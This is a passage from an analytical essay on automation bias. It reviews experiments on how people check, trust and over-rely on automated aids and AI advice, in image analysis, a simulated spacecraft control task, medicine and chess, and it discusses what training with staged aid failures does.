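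The same group had earlier found a qualitative difference between experts and novices in how they judged the shape of the ground in aerial images. Most people assume that light comes from above, which can make a hollow look like a mound. The experts were less prone to this, presumably because of their years of looking at British landscapes lit from the south. Another Aston University study, *Visual expertise for aerial- and ground-views of houses*, tested surveyors from Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency, on matching aerial views of houses to views from the ground. It found no sign that anyone mentally rotated the houses to solve the task, but the surveyors were more diligent than the novices.

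These studies support the checking view, but only for familiar kinds of images, where analysts should be better than novices at judging what is inside a box. An aerial-photograph specialist who moves to radar may keep some speed and diligence but still be close to a novice at deciding whether a bright smear is a tank. Even people with the right background may lack the skill. Setter and colleagues excluded five of their 25 analysts from the main results because they performed poorly and evidently knew little about how targets look on radar. That was reasonable in a test of magnifiers, but it also removed the people who could have shown whether weaker analysts follow a detector more.

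### The missing comparison

Research on target-detection aids for the military has mostly compared machines rather than users. See and colleagues reviewed eight earlier experiments with radar, infrared or simulated images. In their account, the experimenters varied how often the aid was right, how many false alarms it raised, how much time people had or how degraded the images were, but none compared experienced readers with inexperienced ones. The aid's errors greatly affected people's accuracy. In a 1986 experiment in the review, people designated the right target 67% of the time without an aid, 67% with an aid that raised three false alarms per image, and 90% with one that raised only one. The experiments did not test whether veterans would have tolerated the three false alarms better than recruits.

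Researchers can overcome the difficulty of getting access to analysts. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, ran a randomised trial with 32 intelligence analysts working for the US government. Without an automated aid, the analysts judged whether 40 images were photographs or AI-generated, attended a 30-minute lesson on the typical flaws of generated images, and then judged 40 more. The researchers randomised which of two image sets each analyst saw first.

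One group's accuracy rose from about 72% to 73% and the other's from about 68% to 78%, an average gain of between five and six percentage points. The paper reports a gain of nine points, but that is the difference between the two groups' gains, which mainly reflects one set of images being easier than the other. Analysts with no experience in digital forensics gained 9.2 points, those with less than a year gained 5.4, and those with more than a year gained 2.0. Each of these experience groups had about ten people, so Kamali and colleagues rightly treat the pattern as exploratory. It is consistent with experienced people having less to gain, and the inexperienced group had started about 11 points behind the others.

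Before the lesson, the analysts as a group did no better than members of the public, who had averaged about 75% on a larger pool of the same kind of images.

The spread of results in the training trial gives a rough idea of how large a trial of detection aids would need to be. With 16 experienced analysts and 16 novices, each judging 40 objects with wrong cues and 40 similar ones without cues, researchers could reliably detect a difference in L of about ten percentage points, but not one of five. If the detector were right 80% of the time, each person would also need to judge 160 objects with correct cues. This workload is easily manageable, since the Israeli analysts in the 2008 study each judged nearly 1,000 vehicles in two hours or less.

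## Training in which people see the automation fail

Experiments in Berlin suggest that it is worth letting recruits see automation fail during training. Students who had seen an automated aid fail used it more carefully than students who had only been told that it might fail. However, they became more careful only about the kind of failure they had seen, which is a problem when training analysts to use a detector that can fail in several ways.

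### An aid with two jobs

The students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. Its five subsystems automatically kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other cabin conditions within safe limits until something broke, such as a valve or a sensor. An automated aid then raised an alarm and displayed a diagnosis with a recommended repair. Students had to decide whether the diagnosis was right, because a wrong repair left the fault in place. They also had to write down a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared, so they could not give the aid their full attention.

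Students could always check the aid against the spacecraft's own instruments. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, then disappeared after ten seconds. The researchers used these clicks, which showed what each student had looked at, to measure checking in two ways.

To measure how far students relied on the aid's silence, the researchers counted the readings that each student opened per minute in the two minutes before a fault, when the aid indicated that all was well. To measure the checking of diagnoses, they listed the readings that a careful person would need for each fault and calculated

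verification score = needed readings that the student opened ÷ all needed readings

A student who opens two of four needed readings before ordering the repair scores 0.5. This score is better evidence of deference than the agreement rates in the airport experiments, because a skilled person who checks everything and then agrees with the aid still scores 1. Its weakness is that a student may open a reading without taking it in.

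### False diagnoses in training

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) staged false diagnoses in training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) summarises the results. Students who had seen false diagnoses checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning. They did not check more while the aid was silent, but this second finding came from an exploratory analysis.

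A 2008 journal article by the same three researchers, describing an experiment with 24 participants, also reports that people checked more after seeing rare failures in training, though the training did not fully remove complacency. The two publications are similar enough that they may describe the same participants. People who followed a false diagnosis in the test had tended to check less. More checking should therefore reduce commission errors, but this is indirect support for the training.

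A later experiment with the same simulation gives more direct evidence. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) warned 88 engineering students that the aid was not perfect and told them to always check its diagnoses. Half the students received a false diagnosis at the start of the working session. All the students then received at least five correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a false one.

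Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure followed the final false diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (4.5%). An exact test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.049, so one student responding differently could have made the result non-significant. Click records show that, among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the needed readings and the others 92.0%. The students who had seen the failure therefore left about a third as many readings unchecked.

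### Missed alarms in training

Bahner and colleagues staged missed alarms instead. Their 24 engineering students spent one session learning to find and repair faults by hand, then practised on ten faults with the aid on another day. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid detected all ten faults for half the students and missed two for the other half. In the second group, it diagnosed the remaining eight correctly. To make sure students noticed the misses, the researchers had them record every fault and told them after each 20-minute practice unit how well they had done.

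The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults.

| Fault | What the aid did | Warned only | Warned, and had seen missed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9, 11 and 12 | Raised an alarm and gave the right diagnosis | – | – |
| 10 | Raised no alarm | 80% failed to notice in time | 18% failed to notice in time |
| 13 | Raised no alarm | 22% failed to notice in time | 18% failed to notice in time |
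| 14 | Raised an alarm but gave a false diagnosis | 74% of all students followed it | No difference between the groups |

The gap at the first missed alarm is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but its size is very uncertain. The researchers excluded one student for ignoring instructions, which left 23. The percentages fit eight of ten students in one group and two of 11 in the other, a total of 21, so two students seem to be missing from the count. With groups this small, the true difference could be between about 20 and 80 percentage points.

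Students who had seen missed alarms in training also opened more readings while the aid was silent (19.1 per minute compared with 14.4), though the difference was only just significant. It is less clear that the extra watching helped them, because students who noticed the first missed alarm had not checked significantly more than those who overlooked it. The group was so small that a real link could easily have gone undetected, or the training may have taught students which readings to watch. Bahner and colleagues give no results for the two side tasks, so the extra watching may also have made students worse at them.

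By the second missed alarm, the warned-only group had almost caught up. They had apparently learned from one failure on the job what the others had learned in training. The training therefore helped mainly at the first failure, which matters a lot if that failure is dangerous.

Everyone in the experiment received a warning, so it cannot show how much a warning helps compared with no warning. Even after the warning, most students relied on the absence of an alert from the aid. Similarly, in Skitka's second experiment, teaching students about omission errors did not reduce those errors, though it did reduce commission errors.

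### Distrust of one function

Seeing missed alarms did not change how students treated diagnoses. In the first nine faults of the test, both groups opened about 60% of the readings needed to check a diagnosis. At fault 14, nearly three-quarters of the students accepted the false diagnosis, and the proportion was almost the same in both groups.

The groups are hard to compare at fault 14 because even the students who had only been warned about failures had by then seen the aid miss two faults. Overall, most students accepted the aid's false diagnosis even though it had missed the previous fault.

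Bahner and colleagues conclude that people can distinguish a machine's more reliable functions from its less reliable ones, and they consider this desirable. They contrast their results with a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust spread from one function of a system to another. They recommend that training include failures of every function.

The students' behaviour was also quite reasonable given what they had seen. Training with missed alarms had accurately shown one group a weakness of the aid, but all eight diagnoses they received in practice were right, as were the 11 they received in the test before the false one. A run of 19 correct diagnoses is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%, so these students had no grounds for assuming that the next one must be right, but only the warning had given them a reason to doubt it.

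A 2016 experiment supports this reading and suggests that incomplete training could do harm. Its 45 participants each trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulation, with an aid that either worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, they worked for three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. People who had trained with the fault-missing aid showed a very strong automation bias when the aid misdiagnosed a fault. They may have learned in training to trust the aid whenever it gave a diagnosis.

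The 2016 results are also less encouraging than the Berlin ones because the differences in trust that training had produced among the three groups disappeared during the test. The Berlin students practiced and were tested on the same day, so their results cannot show whether the benefit would have lasted a week. However, trust ratings are an imperfect guide to how much people check, and people may remember to watch for a missed alarm even after their general opinion of the aid has recovered.

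The 2016 participants also made many more errors when the aid misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. Similarly, once the Berlin students had all seen a missed alarm, about a fifth overlooked the next one, but 74% followed the false diagnosis. If people are watching, a missed alarm leaves them where they would have been without the aid, whereas a false diagnosis gives them an answer that they have to find evidence against while other tasks are waiting.

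### Following the aid after checking everything

Of the 23 students in Bahner and colleagues' study, 17 followed the false diagnosis. About four-fifths of those 17 had not opened all the readings they needed. They had also checked less on the first nine faults, opening 49% of the needed readings on average, compared with 89% for the students who later rejected the false diagnosis.

But about a fifth of the students who followed the aid, three or four people, had opened every reading needed to prove it wrong. Their clicks can't show whether they noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, or just clicked through the readings out of habit.

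To investigate this, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. They asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the student had checked, and how those readings related to one another. Of the 11 students who had followed the false diagnosis, six had not checked all the needed readings. Another four had opened them all but seemed not to have taken in what they saw. The remaining student could report the contradictory evidence but had followed the aid anyway.

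Eleven people are too few to establish how common each cause is, but only one clearly showed the strong form of automation bias. Four had already opened everything, so telling them to check more would not have helped. They might have done better if they'd been required to say what the readings showed before accepting the diagnosis, just as the radiology residents in the Cîrlig study had to rate each image before seeing the AI's output.

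Even among students who had not experienced an earlier failure, far fewer followed a false diagnosis in the 2010 experiment than in the 2008 one (20% against 74%). Task skill may be one reason, since Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults without the aid, while Bahner and colleagues describe no such test. The 2010 students also checked far more of the needed readings. The comparison is only suggestive because other details of the experiments differed, but it fits the checking view that people who can do the task themselves are less likely to follow wrong advice. The difference in results also means that trainers should not expect one particular error rate from people who have received a warning.

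### Warnings with numbers in them

The Berlin students were warned only that the aid might fail, but more specific information can change behaviour more. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for underwater mines with an automated target recogniser that raised either few or many false alarms. Only some of these people were told its false-alarm rate.

The informed participants trusted the recogniser more. Their readiness to say "mine" also stayed about the same at either rate, while the uninformed participants' readiness changed with the rate. So giving people a number can steady their use of an aid in a way that a general warning may not. But it did not make up for a poor aid. When the recogniser raised many false alarms, participants told mines from other objects less well than they did later in the session without any aid. The researchers used this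 later unaided block for the comparison, rather than an earlier one, because participants had improved with practice.

Telling people that a system is unreliable may do little to reduce their reliance on it when its advice is hard to check. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians, including experts, who followed incorrect AI advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

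### Applying the lesson to an image detector

No published trial appears to have trained imagery analysts by staging a detector's errors, so applying the Berlin results to them requires inference. Suppose a trainer shows recruits 20 water troughs that software has wrongly boxed as trucks. The recruits learn to look inside a box before reporting a truck. They learn nothing about the ground that the software left unmarked, and may go on treating it as clear. Practice with false alarms may therefore reduce compliance with detections without changing reliance on their absence.

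Training that shows only false alarms could even make people rely more on the detector's silence. A detector that marks anything vaguely like a vehicle will draw many false boxes but miss few trucks, so someone who has seen many false boxes could reasonably conclude that unmarked ground has no trucks. Omnicuris, a medical education company, describes a drone simulation in which people relied more on an aid's silence when it was prone to false alarms, and complied more with its alerts when it was prone to misses. This appears to be the collision-avoidance experiment in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*. The extra reliance is justified if the detector misses few trucks, but it is dangerous if the detector also misses trucks and the training has shown only its false alarms.

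The parallel may also not hold, because the spacecraft aid's alarms and diagnoses were visibly different and a student could easily judge them separately, while a box and the absence of a box come from the same judgment by the same software. An analyst who has watched it mistake troughs for trucks may decide that the software is bad at recognizing trucks, and start to search the unmarked ground as well. Bahner and colleagues note that researchers were still debating whether compliance and reliance are independent even for simple warning systems.

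Missed targets probably need more attention in training than false boxes, because analysts are less likely to learn about them at work. An analyst who looks at a false box can see that it contains a trough, not a vehicle. In the spacecraft, a missed fault eventually drove a reading out of its safe range, which may be how the students who had only been warned about failures learned so quickly from the first one. A truck that nobody reports produces no such signal. Trainers therefore need images in which someone has already located every vehicle, and they have to show trainees what the trainees and the software missed.

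Random practice images will not reliably show trainees a miss. If a detector finds 95% of vehicles, a trainee who practises on ten vehicles has a 60% chance of never seeing it miss one (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With 50 vehicles, the chance is still about 8%. A trainer who wants every trainee to see a miss has to choose images that contain one. If too many do, trainees would come to distrust the detector when it reports nothing, even though it is usually right, and would waste time searching empty fields. Also telling them the detector's actual miss rate might limit this, although the mine experiment tested only information about false alarms.

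Training also needs separate examples of miscues. Recruits who practise rejecting boxes on empty farmland have no reason to keep searching afterwards. The airport screeners recognised most of their miscues but still missed more knives, despite a warning and practice with feedback. They seem to have failed at continuing the search after rejecting the cue, and practice that ends when the trainee rejects the box would leave out that step.

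### AI training in medicine

Most recent work on training people to handle AI errors comes from medicine, and much of it teaches people about the errors without having them see the AI fail during training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, all the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. They diagnosed six cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

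According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, average accuracy was 73.3% for physicians who received the erroneous advice and 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. The difference is 11.6 percentage points, or a relative fall of about 14%, though the newsletter gives it as 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower than with error-free advice. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so part of that gap would come from correct advice helping the other group.

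AI-Rx concludes that automation bias "isn't an education problem". The trial can't support that, because it had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have lost more. It does show that a substantial course left physicians vulnerable, much as the warning did in Berlin. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians a similar set of six cases, three with errors. It randomised whether they received a behavioural nudge while they worked, so it doesn't test the training either.

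Some teachers have begun to combine instruction with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, an article on breast imaging, recommends teaching radiologists about AI failures and using simulation. It also describes a scheme where senior residents present selected errors of interpretation to junior ones for discussion. The Berlin experiments did not test the effect of seeing someone else's error, which falls somewhere between hearing a warning and experiencing an error first-hand.

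*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes a general approach to AI literacy based on controlled exposure, by analogy with organisms that develop resistance after contact with a pathogen, but does not report a trial. The analogy fits the Berlin results because a vaccine against one disease usually gives little protection against another.

People who see an AI's errors can also learn to repeat them. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 novice medical students to see correct, misleading or no AI explanations. Misleading explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanations. Vicente et al. (2025) similarly warn that biased AI can harm trainees' learning. The Berlin students were in a much better position to benefit from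 a failure, because they had already learned to find faults by hand and the experimenters gave them feedback on faults the aid had missed. A recruit who cannot yet tell a truck from a trough would need to learn that first, because a wrong box might otherwise teach him to mistake troughs for trucks.

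## How reliance changes after failures during use

When an automated aid fails during use, people trust it less, and one failure usually lowers trust more than one success raises it. Lower trust does not always improve how people use the aid. In a Berlin experiment, students who had seen a failure checked the aid more thoroughly, but in an American experiment, people who had seen an aid err distrusted it even when it was more accurate than they were. In a third experiment, chess players seem to have kept following an AI after its advice had become much worse.

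### Trust and checking as successes add up

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives a fuller account of the spacecraft experiment with 88 students that Reichenbach and colleagues first reported in 2010. Before the final false diagnosis, the aid gave half the students five correct ones over 30 minutes and the other half 20 over two hours. In each half, one group had also seen the aid fail at the start.

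The two-hour groups rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and again after the final failure. Among students who had seen no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks. The false diagnosis at the end, which followed 20 correct ones, brought it down to slightly below its starting level. In the other group, the early failure sharply reduced trust, which was still lower five correct diagnoses later. It recovered slowly over the next ten but did not reach the first group's level. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first.

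Manzey and colleagues conclude that the students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from the early failure. The figure is approximate because the students' last trust rating before the final failure came after the 15th correct diagnosis, not the 20th.

Such a strong reaction to one failure is not necessarily an overreaction. Suppose an analyst judges a detector simply by counting, and 19 of its first 20 boxes have been right (95%). Another correct box raises the estimate to 20 out of 21, or 95.2%, while a wrong one lowers it to 19 out of 21, or 90.5%. The failure moves the estimate 19 times as far as the success does. In general, for someone who counts,

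weight of one failure ÷ weight of one success = r ÷ (1 − r)

where r is the share of correct cues so far. The ratio has no finite value for an aid that has never failed, such as the spacecraft aid before its first false diagnosis. After that failure, a student who kept count could never have returned to an estimate of 100%, however many successes followed.

Students who had seen the early failure opened more of the needed readings throughout the two hours, even as their trust recovered, without taking longer to decide. As Reichenbach and colleagues had predicted, trust rose over a run of successes. Checking did not fall significantly in either group, though they had expected students to become steadily more careless.

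The effect on errors is less clear. The early failure reduced commission errors overall, but nearly all of the reduction came from the short sessions.

| Students who followed the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen no earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Had seen an earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by only one student. The protection may have worn off, or the difference between short and long sessions may be due to chance, since groups of 22 are too small to rule that out. The researchers conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. They base this on the extra checking in the two-hour groups, which was accompanied by only one fewer error. They do not report checking for the half-hour groups, where the errors did differ.

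In the first experiment in the 2012 paper, 56 students worked by hand or with one of three versions of the aid. As the students with an aid gained experience, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but they still opened more than 90% of those they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues regard this as a sensible way to save effort rather than as complacency. However, up to half of the students followed the aid's first false diagnosis.

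### Looking without seeing

Across the two experiments, 29 students made a commission error by following a false diagnosis, and 16 of them had first opened every reading they needed to check it. This was true of 11 of the 18 students who made the error in the first experiment and five of the 11 in the second.

Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways of making the error. In the weak form of automation bias, a person doesn't check. In the strong form, the person checks, notices the contradiction and discounts it. The third way is to look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. Of the five students in the second experiment who had checked everything, only one had knowingly discounted the evidence, and he could not clearly explain why.

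The other four seem to have checked the readings without taking them in. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but the reading they had opened was much lower. The pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire message likewise remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. The fourth student could not recall how two of the readings compared. Among the 77 students who rejected the false diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

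A student might also notice the low flow, follow the aid anyway and misremember the reading afterwards. Timings from the first experiment make this less likely. Students who rejected the false diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, presumably because they had noticed that something did not fit. Those who followed it after opening some or all of the contradictory readings spent no longer than usual, though they would probably have paused if they had seen the contradiction and were deciding whether to dismiss it.

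The same error could happen with photographs. An analyst may zoom in on a box, look straight at a water trough and report a truck because the label led him to expect one. A record of his clicks or eye movements would look like a proper check. His skill at telling trucks from troughs protects him only while he uses it, and he may stop using it after several hundred correct boxes.

### Trust after each success and failure

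The Berlin students rated their trust only once every half-hour. Lee and Moray (1992) had earlier asked people running a simulated pasteurisation plant to rate theirs after every trial. Their trust rose gradually while the plant's pump worked and dropped steeply when it failed, on trials 26 and 40. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, used a similar method with many more failures, so they could compare different kinds of failure.

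Their 75 participants, mostly young adults, looked at 150 pictures and then said which of two images they had seen before. In each of 40 trials, they gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from an "image recognition algorithm", gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

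| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Comparing trials in which the person's own answers were the same isolates the effect of the advice. Wrong advice moved trust about 3.1 times as far as right advice when both of the person's answers were right (3.7 versus 1.2), and about 2.6 times as far when both were wrong (4.2 versus 1.6). One failure therefore offset about three successes, far fewer than in the spacecraft case.

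Someone who judged an algorithm only by counting its successes and failures would weight a failure 2.3 times as heavily as a success if the algorithm was right 70% of the time, four times as heavily at 80% and nine times as heavily at 90%. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in how far trust moved between the groups using these three algorithms. If there was no real difference, people reacted slightly more to failures of the least reliable algorithm than someone counting would, and much less to failures of the most reliable one. But each person using the 90% algorithm saw only about four failures, and a trust rating is not the same as an estimate of accuracy.

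Trust rose by an average of about 1.6 points after a correct result and fell by an average of about 4.3 after an error. At those rates, trust should hold steady when an algorithm is right about 73% of the time, rise if the algorithm is more accurate and fall if it is less accurate. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for the 70% algorithm, 74 for the 80% one and 82 for the 90% one.

Trust also depended on factors unrelated to the algorithm's accuracy. It fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led people to abandon a right answer, but by only 3.7 when they kept the right answer (p = 0.01). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because people partly forgave an error that did no harm. People may instead have followed the wrong advice when they trusted the algorithm more, so their trust had further to fall. Either way, analysts who catch a false box may learn less from it than they should,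 because the box is equally good evidence of the detector's accuracy whether or not it fooled anyone.

In the study by Yang and colleagues, correct advice raised trust more when people's own first answer had been wrong (1.9 points versus 1.2, p < 0.001). There was weaker evidence that wrong advice lowered trust more when their first answer had been right (p = 0.07). If this holds for skilled readers, they should be slower to gain trust in an aid and quicker to lose it, because their first answers are usually right. This is only an inference, since the study did not sort participants by skill. It is consistent with a 2006 paper by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, cited by Manzey and colleagues, on how an aid's failures at tasks people find easy undermine their trust. Experts find more images easy, so more of an aid's errors will look elementary to them.

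In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006), a Georgia Tech dissertation, people trusted an aid less and thought it less reliable when its errors were more recent. Giving recent errors extra weight makes sense if the aid's reliability may have changed, for example after a software update or a move to new terrain. If it hasn't changed, two analysts who have seen the same number of errors may trust the aid differently only because one saw them more recently.

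### Rejecting an aid that does better

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) studied a task much closer to an imagery analyst's. Students at Cameron University looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from a simulated aid. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, the aid made either half or twice as many errors as participants in the first of the three studies had made. Some students saw its answer only after reaching their own, and a bar graph showed running error rates for the student and the aid.

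The students began by assuming that the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even the reliable version and relied more on themselves. They still rated the reliable version as more trustworthy than the unreliable one, but their trust in it was too low, given that it made half as many mistakes as people did.

Whether relying less on the aid was an improvement depends on which aid the students had. Suppose a student working alone makes 20 errors in 100 slides, the better aid makes 10 and the worse one makes 40. A student who had been copying the aid and now ignores it makes 10 more errors if it was the better aid and 20 fewer if it was the worse one. To judge how much to rely on the aid, students need to compare its errors with their own, but people usually find their own errors harder to see. The bar graph was meant to show students that comparison.

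Students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it was not reliable enough to justify that trust. The explanation therefore helped those with the better aid but put those with the worse one at risk. Explaining why a detector confuses shadows with soldiers may make a mistake seem reasonable, but it does not show how often the mistake happens. The explanation would be more useful as a guide to which detections need a second look.

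Timing the explanations might reduce this risk. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving people explanations that support an AI's advice only when their trust is low. The paper notes that people tend to believe plausible explanations without examining them closely, but predicts that they will be more critical when their trust is low. They should then reject good advice less often, without an equal increase in how often they accept bad advice.

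Losing trust helped students more in the spacecraft than on the terrain slides, probably because they could check the spacecraft diagnoses. If they doubted one, they could open two to four readings that would confirm or refute it. Students who doubted the aid's verdict on a slide could only look at the slide again, and they had been making twice as many errors as the aid. Photograph analysts usually can't check a detection independently either, unless they have another image of the place or a different sensor. The national security professionals in the forecasting experiment gave advice little weight even before they had seen any of it fail, so people like them might abandon a good detector after very few errors.

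### An AI that became worse

In these experiments, each aid's underlying accuracy stayed roughly constant. But a detector can also become much less accurate, for example when targets have a new kind of camouflage, and people then risk adjusting too slowly. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five public datasets to measure how much of their accuracy people keep when AI advice is bad.

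In one dataset, 100 people chose chess moves with an AI's advice. For one group, the AI's quality fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th of 30 trials. These players chose a good move 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 20.8% in the five trials after it, and 32.8% in the last five. Of the 48 players whose earlier scores were high enough to analyse individually, only four got back to 90% of their previous level. The players' first answers, given before they saw the AI's advice, hardly changed, so their own chess had not deteriorated.

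A rough calculation suggests that the players went on following the AI at first. Suppose they accepted a share a of its suggestions both before and after the change, regardless of quality, and otherwise chose a good move with probability u:

0.8a + (1 − a)u = 0.696

0.2a + (1 − a)u = 0.208

Solving these gives a ≈ 0.81 and u ≈ 0.24. The drop is therefore about as large as expected if players had kept accepting four in five suggestions. These values also mean that the players had little skill of their own. On these figures, neither the AI nor the players alone would have reached the 32.8% seen in the last five trials, so by then the players had become more selective or the positions were easier.

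Liu's main score is the average share of their earlier performance that people keep after the AI gets worse, and the players kept about 38.5%. But their earlier performance had benefited from the AI's good advice. On the rough estimate above, a player who sensibly ignored the AI from the moment it got worse would have kept only about 35% (0.24 ÷ 0.696). A low score can come from following bad advice or from losing good advice, and an employer would need to respond differently to each.

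Two of the other datasets show why it matters what people knew before the advice. In a trip-planning task with 258 people, accuracy fell by an average of only 1.6 percentage points after misleading advice. Accuracy after the advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task. The more complex versions seemed to make people more vulnerable, but people had done almost as badly on those versions before they saw any advice. In a logical-reasoning task with 249 people, a tutorial made those who had misjudged their own performance more realistic about it, but made no detectable difference to their accuracy when the AI was wrong (a change of −1.4 points, with a confidence interval from −8.9 to 6.0).

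### Lay people judging art and dermatologists judging skin

Liu also compared the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment with 244 lay people who judged art. The dermatologists had 15.5 years' experience on average. The art task had the same design as the skin-lesion task, with 24 images and an AI that was wrong on five of them.

| | Lay people, art | Dermatologists, skin images |
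|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the five images before wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy on the same images after wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Loss, in percentage points | 17.2 | 7.1 |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 85% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 31% | 10% |

The dermatologists lost less than half as much accuracy as the lay people, although both groups started at about 51%. Liu cautions that this difference between two studies is only descriptive, because the tasks and populations differed. Besides being professionals, the dermatologists were 14 years older on average and were judging something they would normally be responsible for.

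The dermatologists were also much less willing to change their minds when the AI was right, and it was right on 19 images and wrong on only five. Wrong advice left the average lay person with about 0.86 fewer correct answers (5 × 0.172). On the 19 images with right advice, lay people corrected 31% of their mistakes, so they gained overall if they had initially misjudged more than about 15% of those images. If they had misjudged more than about 19%, they gained more than the dermatologists, whose overall accuracy rose by only about one point. Liu does not report the share they misjudged, but it seems likely to have exceeded both thresholds, because they had misjudged almost half of the other five images.

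Lay people who were more accurate after wrong advice tended to be less accurate on the images with right advice (a correlation of −0.42). Some resisted bad advice by resisting advice in general. The correlation was weaker among the dermatologists, who accepted so little advice, right or wrong, that there was less variation to explain.
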